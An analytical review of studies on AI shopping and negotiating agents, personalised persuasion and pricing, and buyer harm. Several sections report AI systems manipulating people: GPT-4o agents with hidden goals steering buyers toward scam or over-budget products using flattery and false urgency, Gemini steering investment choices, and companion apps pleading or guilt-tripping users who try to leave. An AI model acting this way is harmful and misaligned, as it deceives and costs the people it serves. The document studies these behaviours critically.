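The counterparts were also AI agents, which may be more or less patient with rudeness than people are. One entry, The Art of the Deal, was an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan. A human shopper might also walk away, or might give in to end an unpleasant conversation. One of the agents that claimed the most value succeeded because of a weakness in AI counterparts, so its results don't show how it would do against people. Vaccaro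 warns that what works against an AI agent differs from what works against a human.

The preprint covers only negotiations between AI agents and leaves negotiations with people to future research. It uses human responses only to check the satisfaction ratings that AI agents gave after bargaining. The correlation between AI and human ratings was 0.576, so the AI ratings account for about a third of the variation in the human ones. Neither the preprint nor MIT Sloan's announcement reports prices from bargaining between these agents and people, so neither shows whether the agents that beat other agents also beat people.

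### A week of trading by proxy at Anthropic

Project Deal brought AI negotiators closer to ordinary commerce by having them trade real people's belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, the office's messaging service, without consulting them again.

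The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total and people then exchanged the goods.

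Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the markets and estimates that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each advantage was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. In an extreme case, the same person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

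Comparing average prices exaggerates the buyer's loss. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated gap for the same item, probably because the two pairings traded different goods.

The Opus advantage comes entirely from the mixed markets, where nobody carried out the deals. This matters little for the prices, since people could not influence any of the markets after the interviews. A bigger weakness is that the agents' choices determined which items sold. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus's effect on prices could be overstated if Opus was better at finding promising trades. The company also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the stronger one gets better deals.

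Price is also only part of what these buyers gained or lost. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, which was probably worth little to him however good the price. A ten-minute interview can easily miss what a buyer already owns, and a stronger negotiator can't prevent this kind of loss without that information.

### Whether people noticed that they had the weaker agent

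After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets, without knowing which one was real or which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average rating was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Satisfaction with deals was slightly higher for Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

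The fairness scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other meant unfair to the seller, a Haiku user who overpaid for one item and sold another for too little would give one high score and one low one. Those scores would average near 4 even if she had noticed both losses.

Participants also ranked the whole set of things they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the true share who prefer Opus results could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%, so a clear majority might favour the stronger agent.

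Preferring the Haiku results wasn't necessarily a mistake. The agents had bought different things in different markets, and someone might sensibly pay a few dollars more to get the lamp she wanted instead of a board game. The survey shows that people can get prices this much worse without obviously complaining. A shopper who has an agent haggle for her would be even less likely to notice, because she would see only one result.

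Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who did it didn't pay less. In this market at least, people could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to haggle harder.

### Simulated shopping for electronics, cars and houses

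In Project Deal, colleagues traded with each other, whereas *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which a customer's agent bargains with a merchant's. The researchers collected real retail prices for 100 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and had a language model estimate the seller's cost for each. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller for 50 of these products. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the cost and only the buyer received the budget.

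When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides, buyers paid an average of $1,423,090. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, the average rose by 2.1%, or about $30,000. Two small Qwen models also paid more, by about 1% to 2%. These comparisons use only 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal, so they leave out any harm from failed negotiations.

The average payment was $1.4 million, so houses dominate the result, and a 2% overpayment on houses may not apply to headphones. The average percentage discount from the retail price gives expensive items less influence. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1% off as a buyer and GPT-3.5 got 3.0%, so a GPT-3.5 user would pay about 3.3% more than a DeepSeek-R1 user for a typical product.

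The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's model did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts were only 2.6 percentage points apart, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points.

Weak buyer agents also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. GPT-3.5 agreed to a price above its budget in about 6% of cases, and the smaller Qwen model in about 12%. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, four of the nine models sometimes paid more than retail. Zhu and colleagues found that this often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary.

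Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the researchers conclude that their agents settled too early. The experiment's design explains part of that pattern. An agent whose budget is 10% below the retail price can buy only at a discount of at least 10%, however poorly it bargains, so completed deals at low budgets will show larger discounts. The overpayments are better evidence that a large budget can cost the buyer money, because no budget limit required them.

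### Why a stronger model doesn't always get the better price

Project Deal and the simulated market suggest that whoever has the more capable model pays less or earns more. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a more complicated pattern in 9,840 negotiations between models. In each, a supplier and a retailer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the retailer knew how strong demand was.

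Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one took more in either role. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the joint profit when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini kept only 48% as the seller. But when the researchers paired the top models of three companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave most of the profit away whenever it was selling. The table shows the seller's share of the joint profit, calculated here from the buyers' shares and the differences between pairings that the paper reports:

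| Seller | GPT-5.2 buying | Gemini 3 Pro buying | Qwen3-Max buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Max | 34% | 21% | 9% |

Qwen3-Max conceded the most as a seller against every buyer, but as a buyer it left every seller with the least. It seems to favour the buyer whichever side it is on, since a model that was bad at bargaining would do badly in both roles. A merchant who chose it as a sales agent for its general ability would lose money to customers.

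Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. The table alone doesn't establish this, because it compares three companies' best models, none clearly weaker than the others. The negotiations in which each Alibaba model bargained with itself are stronger evidence. The seller kept 47% with the oldest and smallest model, 33% with the middle one and 9% with Qwen3-Max. If everyone in a market switched to the better model, sellers would keep less.

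More capable models did consistently produce more profit to divide. The top models realised 98.9% of the possible joint profit and the weakest group 91.0%. The weakest group also agreed to deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top models never did. GPT-4o-mini did worst, agreeing to such deals in 36.2% of its negotiations. Every agent in the MIT competition ran on that model. Although this task involved harder arithmetic than haggling over a chair, GPT-4o-mini's poor performance is another reason not to treat the competition's results as a guide to current sales agents.

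The studies' findings about capability differ partly because researchers defined it differently. Zhu and colleagues classed DeepSeek-R1 as strong because it had done well in their own simulated market, so the models they classed as weak would be expected to get worse prices. In a better test, they compared six sizes of one Qwen model, and the larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. That fits the results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Within one company's range, the more capable model usually gets the better price when it faces a less capable one.

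Results also depend on which opponent a model faces. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that better models don't negotiate better, but it paired each model with a copy of itself. If a new model is tougher as a buyer and tougher by the same amount as a seller, the price between two copies may not change. Such a test would not show an advantage like the one in Project Deal.

Studies can also disagree because some measure the price per deal and others measure total earnings. In the simulated consumer market, GPT-4o-mini made the most profit on each completed sale but completed few of them, and GPT-4.1 earned the most overall. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by contrast, reports games in which the highest earners were custom-built statistical agents whose aggressive proposals were often refused. How hard a sales agent can profitably bargain depends on how often its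 customers walk away, and tests with AI buyers can't show how often people would.

Instructions can outweigh all of these differences. Liang and Xu told each agent how much every extra round of bargaining would cost it. Buyers got about 71% of the profit when delay cost them little and the seller a lot, and about 40% when the costs were reversed. Project Deal's users, by contrast, gained nothing by asking their agents to be aggressive. A stated cost of delay changes which offers are worth accepting, while an agent told to "negotiate hard" has to work out what that means.

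In the supply-chain study, each side knew the other's cost of delay. A shop's agent would normally have to find out that a customer needs a coat by Friday, but the buyer agents that revealed their budgets when asked might also reveal a deadline.

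## Testing whether personalised messages sell more or raise willingness to pay

Shoppers reveal their budgets and deadlines when they chat with a shop. A customer who writes that she needs a smart coat by Friday for a job interview has hinted that she is nervous and revealed that she can't wait for the sales. The agent could use this to decide which coats to show her, what to say about them or, if the shop allows it, how much to charge. People call all three "personalisation", but each affects buyers differently.

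An agent can help a buyer mainly by matching the product to her stated needs, since she may get a coat that suits her better for the same price. She can lose if the agent uses the interview as an excuse to show her only the most expensive coats.

Tailoring the sales pitch for a coat to a buyer's personality, age or sex doesn't change the coat. It can help her by drawing her attention to a real feature that she cares about and would have missed, but it can also cost her money by making her willing to pay more than the coat is worth to her.

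Personalised pricing moves money between the buyer and the seller. A lower price may let someone buy who otherwise couldn't, but raising the price takes surplus from a buyer who would have bought anyway.

The Princeton chatbots linked sponsored books to shoppers' stated tastes, but they also used many other tactics. Measuring the effect of personalisation requires an experiment that changes only whether the pitch is personalised.

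### Why the test needs a message for the wrong person

In a good test, the same model sells the same product at the same price, and a computer randomly decides what the model knows about each buyer. Some buyers get a message written without personal data, some get one written for their own profile, and some get one written for somebody else's. The last group is easy to leave out, but the results are hard to interpret without it. The table shows three invented outcomes, as buyers per 1,000 people:

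| What is really happening | No personal data | Own profile | Someone else's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good fit persuades people | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Any specific, detailed message persuades people | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| A bad fit puts people off | 50 | 50 | 40 |

A researcher can't tell the first row from the second by comparing only the first two columns, or from the third by comparing only the last two. In the third row, using personal data gains the seller nothing over sending everyone the same message.

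The measured effect of personalisation also depends on the quality of the general message. A model asked to write for "a person who is curious and loves art" has specific details to use, whereas a bare request for an advert tends to produce clichés. Suppose a clichéd general message sells to 50 people in 1,000, a carefully written one to 58 and a personalised one to 60. Personalisation then appears to raise sales by 20% compared with the clichéd message, but by about 3% compared with the careful one.

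### Phones, sneakers and a weekend in Rome

The best-known early evidence comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They used GPT-3 and later ChatGPT to write adverts for people with different personality traits. The traits came from the Big Five, a standard set in psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers left out neuroticism in some of the studies. Participants filled in a questionnaire to measure their own traits, but they didn't buy anything in the studies.

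In the table, a figure such as 0.40 means people one standard deviation higher on a trait rated the matching advert 0.40 standard deviations higher. "Unclear" means the result could easily be due to chance.

| Product | People | What they saw | Effect on ratings | Effect on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 120 | Adverts for opposite personalities, side by side | Extraversion 0.40, openness 0.36, conscientiousness 0.29, agreeableness unclear | Not measured |
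| iPhone | 471 | The same | Extraversion 0.29, conscientiousness 0.20, openness 0.16, agreeableness unclear | Not measured |
| Nike sneakers | 192 | Adverts for opposite personalities, side by side | Extraversion 0.19, openness 0.19, the other two unclear | Not measured |
| iPhone | 192 | Four adverts, one at a time | Extraversion 0.35, openness 0.24 | Extraversion +$33, openness +$19 (unclear) |
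| iPhone | 320 | One advert each, for extraverts or introverts | 0.25 | 0.04 (unclear) |
| Weekend in Rome | 297 | A personalised advert and a general one | +0.43 on a seven-point scale | +$117 |
| Nike sneakers | 297 | A personalised advert and a general one | +0.17 (unclear) | +$5 (unclear) |

People fairly consistently gave higher ratings to adverts that matched their openness or extraversion. The evidence that matching raises willingness to pay is much weaker. The $33 is how much more people would pay for an iPhone after seeing the extraverted advert for each standard deviation increase in their extraversion. When Matz and colleagues ran a stricter, preregistered version in which each person saw only one advert, the effect on willingness to pay almost disappeared. Extraverts were willing to spend more on the phone whichever advert they saw.

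All the iPhone studies also compared adverts written for different personalities, with no neutral advert. An introvert who prefers the quiet advert may like it, or may just dislike the one about parties. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

Their last study does include a general advert. They invited back people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, picked each person's most extreme trait and had ChatGPT write an advert for it. The $117 is the difference between people who saw the personalised Rome advert first and people who saw the general one first. With fewer than 300 people, the true difference could be anywhere from about $5 to $230 (calculated here from the published results). Comparing each person's answers to both adverts gave a smaller gain of $58 (range about $23 to $94). That estimate is more precise, although people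 who see both versions may guess what the study is about.

The general advert may also have been a weak comparison. ChatGPT was told only to write a short advert for a weekend getaway to Rome, and the published example is about 70 words of stock phrases followed by hashtags. The three personalised examples are 95 to 120 words long and suggest more things to do. Some of the $58 or $117 could therefore come from longer and livelier writing rather than personalisation. Giving some participants an advert written for another participant would have tested this.

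Even when an advert does raise willingness to pay, at a fixed price it can harm only the people who would not have bought without it. Suppose the trip costs $600 and the advert raises what people would pay by $117. A woman who values the trip at $700 would have bought it anyway and still pays $600. A man who values it at $550 would have stayed at home, but he is now willing to pay $667, so he goes and loses $50. If the advert told him about something he will enjoy, the trip may be worth more to him than he thought, and he may not lose anything.

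*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 400 people and an invented phone. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line adverts for people high in openness or neuroticism. Among people who saw the openness advert, those high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for the rest. The neuroticism advert did worse with the people it was written for, at 3.77 against 4.15, though this difference may be due to chance. Both comparisons are between different people who saw the same advert. Open-minded people may be keener on new phones in general, just as extraverts would pay more for an iPhone, so matching the advert to their personality may not have caused their higher score.

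### Clicks, likes and purchases

*Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) summarises an experiment by Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar in which an Indian seller of eco-friendly products sent WhatsApp adverts to 21,328 existing customers. A computer assigned each customer to receive a personalised AI-made video, a personalised picture with text, or a video that was the same for everyone. The click rate was 9.4 percentage points higher for the personalised video than for the personalised picture, and 6.5 points higher than for the general video.

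The 6.5-point figure is the better measure of personalisation, because the other comparison also changes the format. Subtracting one figure from the other shows that the general video beat the personalised picture by 2.9 points.

The marketing team controlled the wording and the AI only produced the videos, so even the 6.5-point gain does not measure how well a language model tailors a pitch. The videos greeted customers by name and suggested products based on past purchases. One customer who had bought dishwashing liquid, for example, heard about a new range of cleaner sheets. The gain could come from the name, the choice of product or the novelty of a celebrity's avatar addressing the customer personally. Customers can click without buying, and the brief reports no purchases.

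The brief's cost estimates show why sellers may personalise even if the effect is small. Text is cheaper than video, and the researchers estimate that 10,000 personalised videos would cost about $13 each, including the fee for recording the celebrity, and 100,000 would cost about $2.20 each.

When a language model wrote the personalised text, there was little clear gain. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran adverts for a travel article on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. They tested a picture without text, a general advert and three personalised adverts on each of four groups: women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults over 55. The personalised adverts changed the tone, added themes likely to appeal to the group, or emphasised suitable parts of the article. The researchers counted likes, shares, comments and saves.

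None of the three kinds of personalisation had a clear overall effect. Changing the tone to suit older adults lowered their response rate to about 14%, compared with 19% for the general advert. Each advert reached only about 500 to 800 people, so a difference within any one group would need to be around five percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Averaged across the four groups, response rates were 20.5% for the general advert and between 21.5% and 23% for the personalised ones, so a small benefit is quite possible.

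The test was not fully random either, because Meta splits the audience between adverts but then shows each advert to the people in its share who seem most likely to respond. In a separate trial, the researchers let Meta choose the audience freely and found that the wording changed who saw the advert. Men made up 62.7% of the audience for the picture alone but 54.4% when the text used a tone meant for women. A personalised advert can therefore get more clicks because Meta shows it to people who are more likely to click, even if it persuades nobody.

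The researchers also asked 800 people which adverts they preferred. Men, women and young adults most often chose the general one, yet it did no better than the others on Meta. The ratings in the phone and sneaker studies may likewise not predict what people do when they see an advert.

Some trials track purchases but test something other than personalisation. Chicago Booth describes experiments in which Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu compared AI-written and human-written emails for Wine Access, an online wine seller. Both kinds increased purchases. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) comes closer, with experiments on more than a million customers of a video game company, some of whom got personalised emails. Its abstract reports better short-term results from AI revision and personalisation, and mixed effects on whether customers stayed. The gains it quantifies, up to 22% more opened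 emails and 20% more clicks, are for AI-revised emails, so they don't show what personalisation contributed.

No published trial appears to have tested whether giving a language-model sales agent buyers' personal data makes it sell more or gets buyers to spend more.

### What debates and donations add

Research on political persuasion comes closer to that test. Salvi and colleagues' 2025 debate study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave the model demographic information about its opponent. According to Meguellati and colleagues, the model with this information out-persuaded human debaters in roughly two-thirds of cases. That figure compares a model that has personal data with a person, so it doesn't separate the effect of the data from any advantage the model would have had without it. According to El Fraihi and colleagues, the study found that personalisation itself significantly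 increased persuasion.

A much larger study found only a small benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk with language models about political issues. They tried three ways of using personal data:

- giving the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it;
- training the model on conversations that included such information, along with details such as age and party;
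- using a second model, trained on the same kind of information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point. With a basic instruction to be persuasive, the model moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added another 2.3.

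The benefit was probably small partly because every model in the study was having a conversation. Someone who spends nine minutes explaining her views gives the model plenty to respond to, even if it has no stored data about her. The 0.43 points therefore measure what stored data adds to a conversation. That is closer to a sales agent's situation than to an advert's, since an advert has to be tailored without hearing from the person. A shop's records might still help more with selling than a person's age or politics help with changing her mind, because past purchases are a good guide to what she will buy next.

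People can also give away real money without a personalised pitch. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional fundraiser or, for comparison, with an AI about something unrelated. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, and it received no personal data in any group.

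The paper's experiments on political opinions suggest that the amount of information matters. The AI normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Still, a donor gets no product that could turn out to be worth less than its price, so the extra 14.7 pence is not a loss of buyer surplus. Donors also choose the amount, whereas shoppers usually decide whether an item is worth a given price. The participants were giving up part of a small bonus they had just received, which probably hurts less than spending their own savings. A shop therefore can't use the result to estimate how much more its customers would spend. When the researchers gave people a new £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect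 on how much they donated.

### A different price for each buyer

The clearest way for a shop to profit from personal data is to charge each customer a different price, which economists call price discrimination. Suppose a coat is worth $70, $110 and $150 to three buyers, and an agent can estimate these values well enough to charge each of them $10 less (the figures are invented):

| Worth to the buyer | Surplus at a fixed price of $100 | Personal price | Surplus at the personal price |
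|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $0 (doesn't buy) | $60 | $10 |
| $110 | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| $150 | $50 | $140 | $10 |

One buyer gets a coat she couldn't otherwise afford, a second notices no difference, and the third, who values the coat most, pays $40 more. Total buyer surplus falls from $60 to $30. It could have risen if the first two buyers had received larger discounts or the third a smaller increase.

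Personal prices would also make a persuasive pitch more dangerous. The woman who valued the Rome trip at $700 paid $600 for it, however much she liked the advert. If an agent could see that the advert had made her willing to pay $817, it might charge her $800, and she would lose $100 instead of gaining $100.

In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), language models acting as merchants in simulations put together a different package and price for each customer, based on which offers that customer had accepted or rejected. The customers were all artificial, and their prices differed because they received different products.

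*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) shows how haggling can lead to different prices for different buyers, even when the seller has no customer data. The most successful seller models started with prices far above their costs and lowered their offers gradually, so buyers who held out paid less than those who gave in early. The strongest models also took a similar share of the gains from trade whether an item cost $20 or $2,000.

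People who bargained with GPT-3.5 over an imaginary car also ended up with very different prices. But the model had no profiles of them, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can work out who would pay more and charge them more.

Human sellers may avoid charging people different prices for fear of annoying them. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Andreas Leibbrandt in which sellers tended to overcharge customers who valued the product less, to avoid antagonising those who valued it more. Customers generally didn't reject different prices. An agent that quotes prices in a private chat might be less likely to annoy customers, since they can't see what others are paying.

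No published experiment appears to have compared a language model that sets or negotiates prices using personal data about each human buyer with the same model selling without that data. It is therefore unclear whether personal data would help an agent charge people more, or whether the agent could learn just as much by naming a high price and seeing who objects.

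## Finding the buyers and purchases where losses concentrate

Some buyers can lose while most gain, whether an agent sets personal prices or pushes harder when people don't object. In an invented example, an agent leaves 95% of buyers $3 better off and the other 5% $40 worse off. The average buyer gains $0.85 (0.95 × $3 − 0.05 × $40). Even a trial that measured buyer surplus perfectly would show an average gain, although 50 of every 1,000 buyers would lose a total of $2,000.

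Researchers can identify those 50 buyers only if they recorded a trait the 50 share. If all 50 are new to the product, and newcomers make up 10% of buyers, then half of the newcomers lose. The average newcomer loses $18.50, while everyone else gains $3. If the researchers split the same buyers by a trait unrelated to the losses, both groups show an average gain of $0.85.

Losses are most likely to concentrate in purchases where the buyer is inexperienced, can't easily check the quality, has a lot at stake, feels attached to the agent, is short of time or has no outside price to compare. But people may do badly in these situations even without an agent. Newcomers to cameras probably buy worse cameras than photographers do, whoever serves them. Inexperience is a risk factor for harm from the agent only if the agent increases newcomers' losses more than other buyers' losses.

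### Bad products in imagined purchases

The sponsored books in the Princeton experiment were as good as the others. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested agents that promoted bad products. They asked 116 adults to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop for an imagined user with a stated budget and needs. Each choice had four options. One suited the user best, and the others were:

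- a suspiciously cheap offer, available only by pre-order and with few or no reviews, modelled on scams that sell products that don't exist;
- an option that broke the budget and did more than the user needed;
- an option with a low initial price and a subscription that would break the budget over time.

Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Some had a neutral agent, some had an agent with a hidden goal of promoting one of the bad options, and the rest had an agent with the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

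| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Choices that moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Average rating of the best option, before and after | 6.22, 7.22 | 6.41, 5.81 | 6.49, 5.15 |
| People who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for the first row. These come from its detailed results.)

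Participants were choosing for an imagined user with no money at stake, so the percentages don't show how many people would buy a bad product for themselves. The first row also counts moves from one harmful option to another, which may not have left that user worse off. The second row is more informative. It shows that the neutral agent helped people find the best option in nearly a third of choices, while the manipulative agents almost never did. Buyers can therefore lose out when an agent doesn't help them find the best option, even if it doesn't steer them to a harmful one.

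Sabour and colleagues also examined which people chose worst. In the purchases, people with lower self-esteem made worse changes (p = 0.03), while age, education and familiarity with the type of product made no clear difference. But the analysis included 27 terms besides the type of agent, and one or two of those would usually pass the significance threshold by chance. It also pooled the three agents, so it can't show whether the manipulative agents affected people with low self-esteem more or whether those people also chose worse with the neutral agent.

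The same problem affects the paper's comparison between purchases and emotional decisions. Another 117 adults considered how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. The manipulative agents raised the rate at which this group moved to harmful options by 29 to 30 percentage points, nearly the same as the 31 to 33 points for purchases. The researchers conclude that people are easier to sway on financial matters because this group moved to harmful options less often than the buyers did. But the group also moved to them less often with the neutral agent (12.8%).

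### Investments and supplements at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the finance task, 3,309 of them divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one.

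About a third of participants then read cards that favoured one fund. The others talked to Gemini, which argued for one fund. In some conversations it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and in the rest it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Everyone then divided the money again. Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, about 65% switched to the promoted one after the manipulative version, 62% after the goal-only version, and 35% after the cards (calculated here from the published counts).

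Participants received an extra bonus, $1 in the United States, which they could keep or stake on their chosen mix of funds. They staked it in 62.3% of cases after the manipulative version, 59.9% after the version with only a goal and 52.1% after the cards. Participants believed this money was at stake, but the researchers invested none of it and told them so afterwards.

Participants who staked their dollar may even have made the better choice. The researchers told them that it would double if the investment grew by more than 5%, halve if it fell by more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. If doubling and halving were equally likely, a staked dollar would be worth $1.25 on average. The steady fund was described as losing about 2% in a bad year, which would have cost a participant nothing under these rules.

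Switching funds isn't a loss in itself either, because the agent promoted the steady fund to some people and the risky one to others. The task shows that a conversation can influence investment choices more than slanted written arguments can. It had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the agent's goal from the effect of talking the decision over.

In the health task, which was closer to a purchase, participants could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a fictitious supplement. 11.0% did so after the manipulative version, 9.9% after the version with only a goal and 9.7% after the cards. These differences could easily be due to chance. The cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive in this task, and participants found Gemini less knowledgeable and helpful about health than about finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's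 built-in safeguards on health topics may have contributed.

In both studies, agents given only a hidden goal steered people's choices about as much as agents given explicit tactics, on most measures. Banning specific manipulative tactics might therefore protect buyers very little if agents could still pursue the seller's goal.

Neither study shows what happens when a buyer could lose thousands of dollars, and Akbulut and colleagues say that deliberately causing participants real harm would be unethical. People may choose a loan more carefully than headphones, but even a rare mistake with a loan can be expensive. If an agent moves 30% of shoppers to headphones worth $5 less to them, the average loss is $1.50 per shopper. If it moves 1% of borrowers to a loan costing $2,000 more, the average loss is $20 per borrower, but such a small change in behaviour would be hard to detect in a trial.

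### Companions that keep people talking

A buyer may find it harder to refuse an agent she is fond of. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners and earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, which found that about half of Replika users have romantic relationships with their companions.

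De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in short conversations on six apps, and ended 200 conversations on each with a scripted goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as pleading or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never used these tactics.

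The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 adults in the United States, who had each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. After a neutral goodbye from Jessie, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When Jessie said she had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds. Pleading, complaining or pretending to grab the user's arm kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

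Participants had nothing to buy, so the experiment measured lost time rather than lost money. They were paid for the extra minutes but didn't know beforehand that they would be. Many stayed out of politeness. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 43% of people answered courteously and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. A shopper who has declined a laptop sleeve might likewise keep chatting to avoid seeming rude, which would give the agent another chance to sell it.

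The "one more thing" reply worked even without attachment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it kept people talking about equally well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. But fifteen minutes with a new chatbot is very different from months with a companion, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that longer relationships could make appeals to guilt more effective. Their experiments don't show whether attached users spend more.

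We also can't rely on users to abandon an app that does this. Another 1,137 people imagined receiving one of the replies and rated their intention to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. Pleading scored about 70 and grabbing about 74, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The "one more thing" reply, which had held people longest, scored 43, no higher than the neutral goodbye.

### Whether inexperienced buyers lose more or gain more

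In trials on a large retail platform, AI tools raised sales most among less experienced customers. Fang and colleagues conclude that these customers benefit disproportionately, similar to earlier findings that generative AI helps low-skilled workers most. This is the strongest case against treating inexperience as a danger, but the trials measured sales rather than buyer surplus, and inexperienced customers may also be easier to mislead.

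The table shows how both could be true of one agent. It gives the surplus that an experienced buyer and a newcomer get from buying a camera (the figures are invented):

| | No help | Honest agent | Sponsored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced buyer | $30 | $31 | $29 |
| Newcomer | $20 | $31 | $22 |

The sponsored agent leaves the newcomer $2 better off and the experienced buyer $1 worse off than they would be with no help. Compared with an honest agent, it costs the newcomer $9 and the experienced buyer $2. A shop that says its agent helps newcomers most and a regulator that says sponsorship hurts them most could therefore both be right.

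Fang and colleagues' evidence is mainly about how buyers fare compared with having less help, and it tentatively suggests that newcomers gain more. Sabour and colleagues included an honest agent for comparison. People who knew less about the products did no worse in their study, but the pooled analysis can't show whether the manipulative agents affected those people more. The study also excluded anyone who had never used a language model or personal assistant. It is plausible that slanted agents do most harm to inexperienced buyers, but these studies don't test that.

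### Unverifiable quality, deadlines and missing prices

A buyer soon learns whether a coat is warm, but she may never learn whether a supplement worked or whether a different insurance policy would have paid her claim. Returns and ratings won't reveal such losses, so the seller has less reason to avoid causing them. This is a good reason to expect larger losses on such products, though it isn't measured evidence. Most shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* failed to notice the steering, but they all had the same limited means of checking the books, so the experiment can't show how much shoppers would have benefited from better information. In the supplement task at Google DeepMind, the agent had no clear effect on purchases of a product whose benefits nobody could check, which counts slightly against this expectation.

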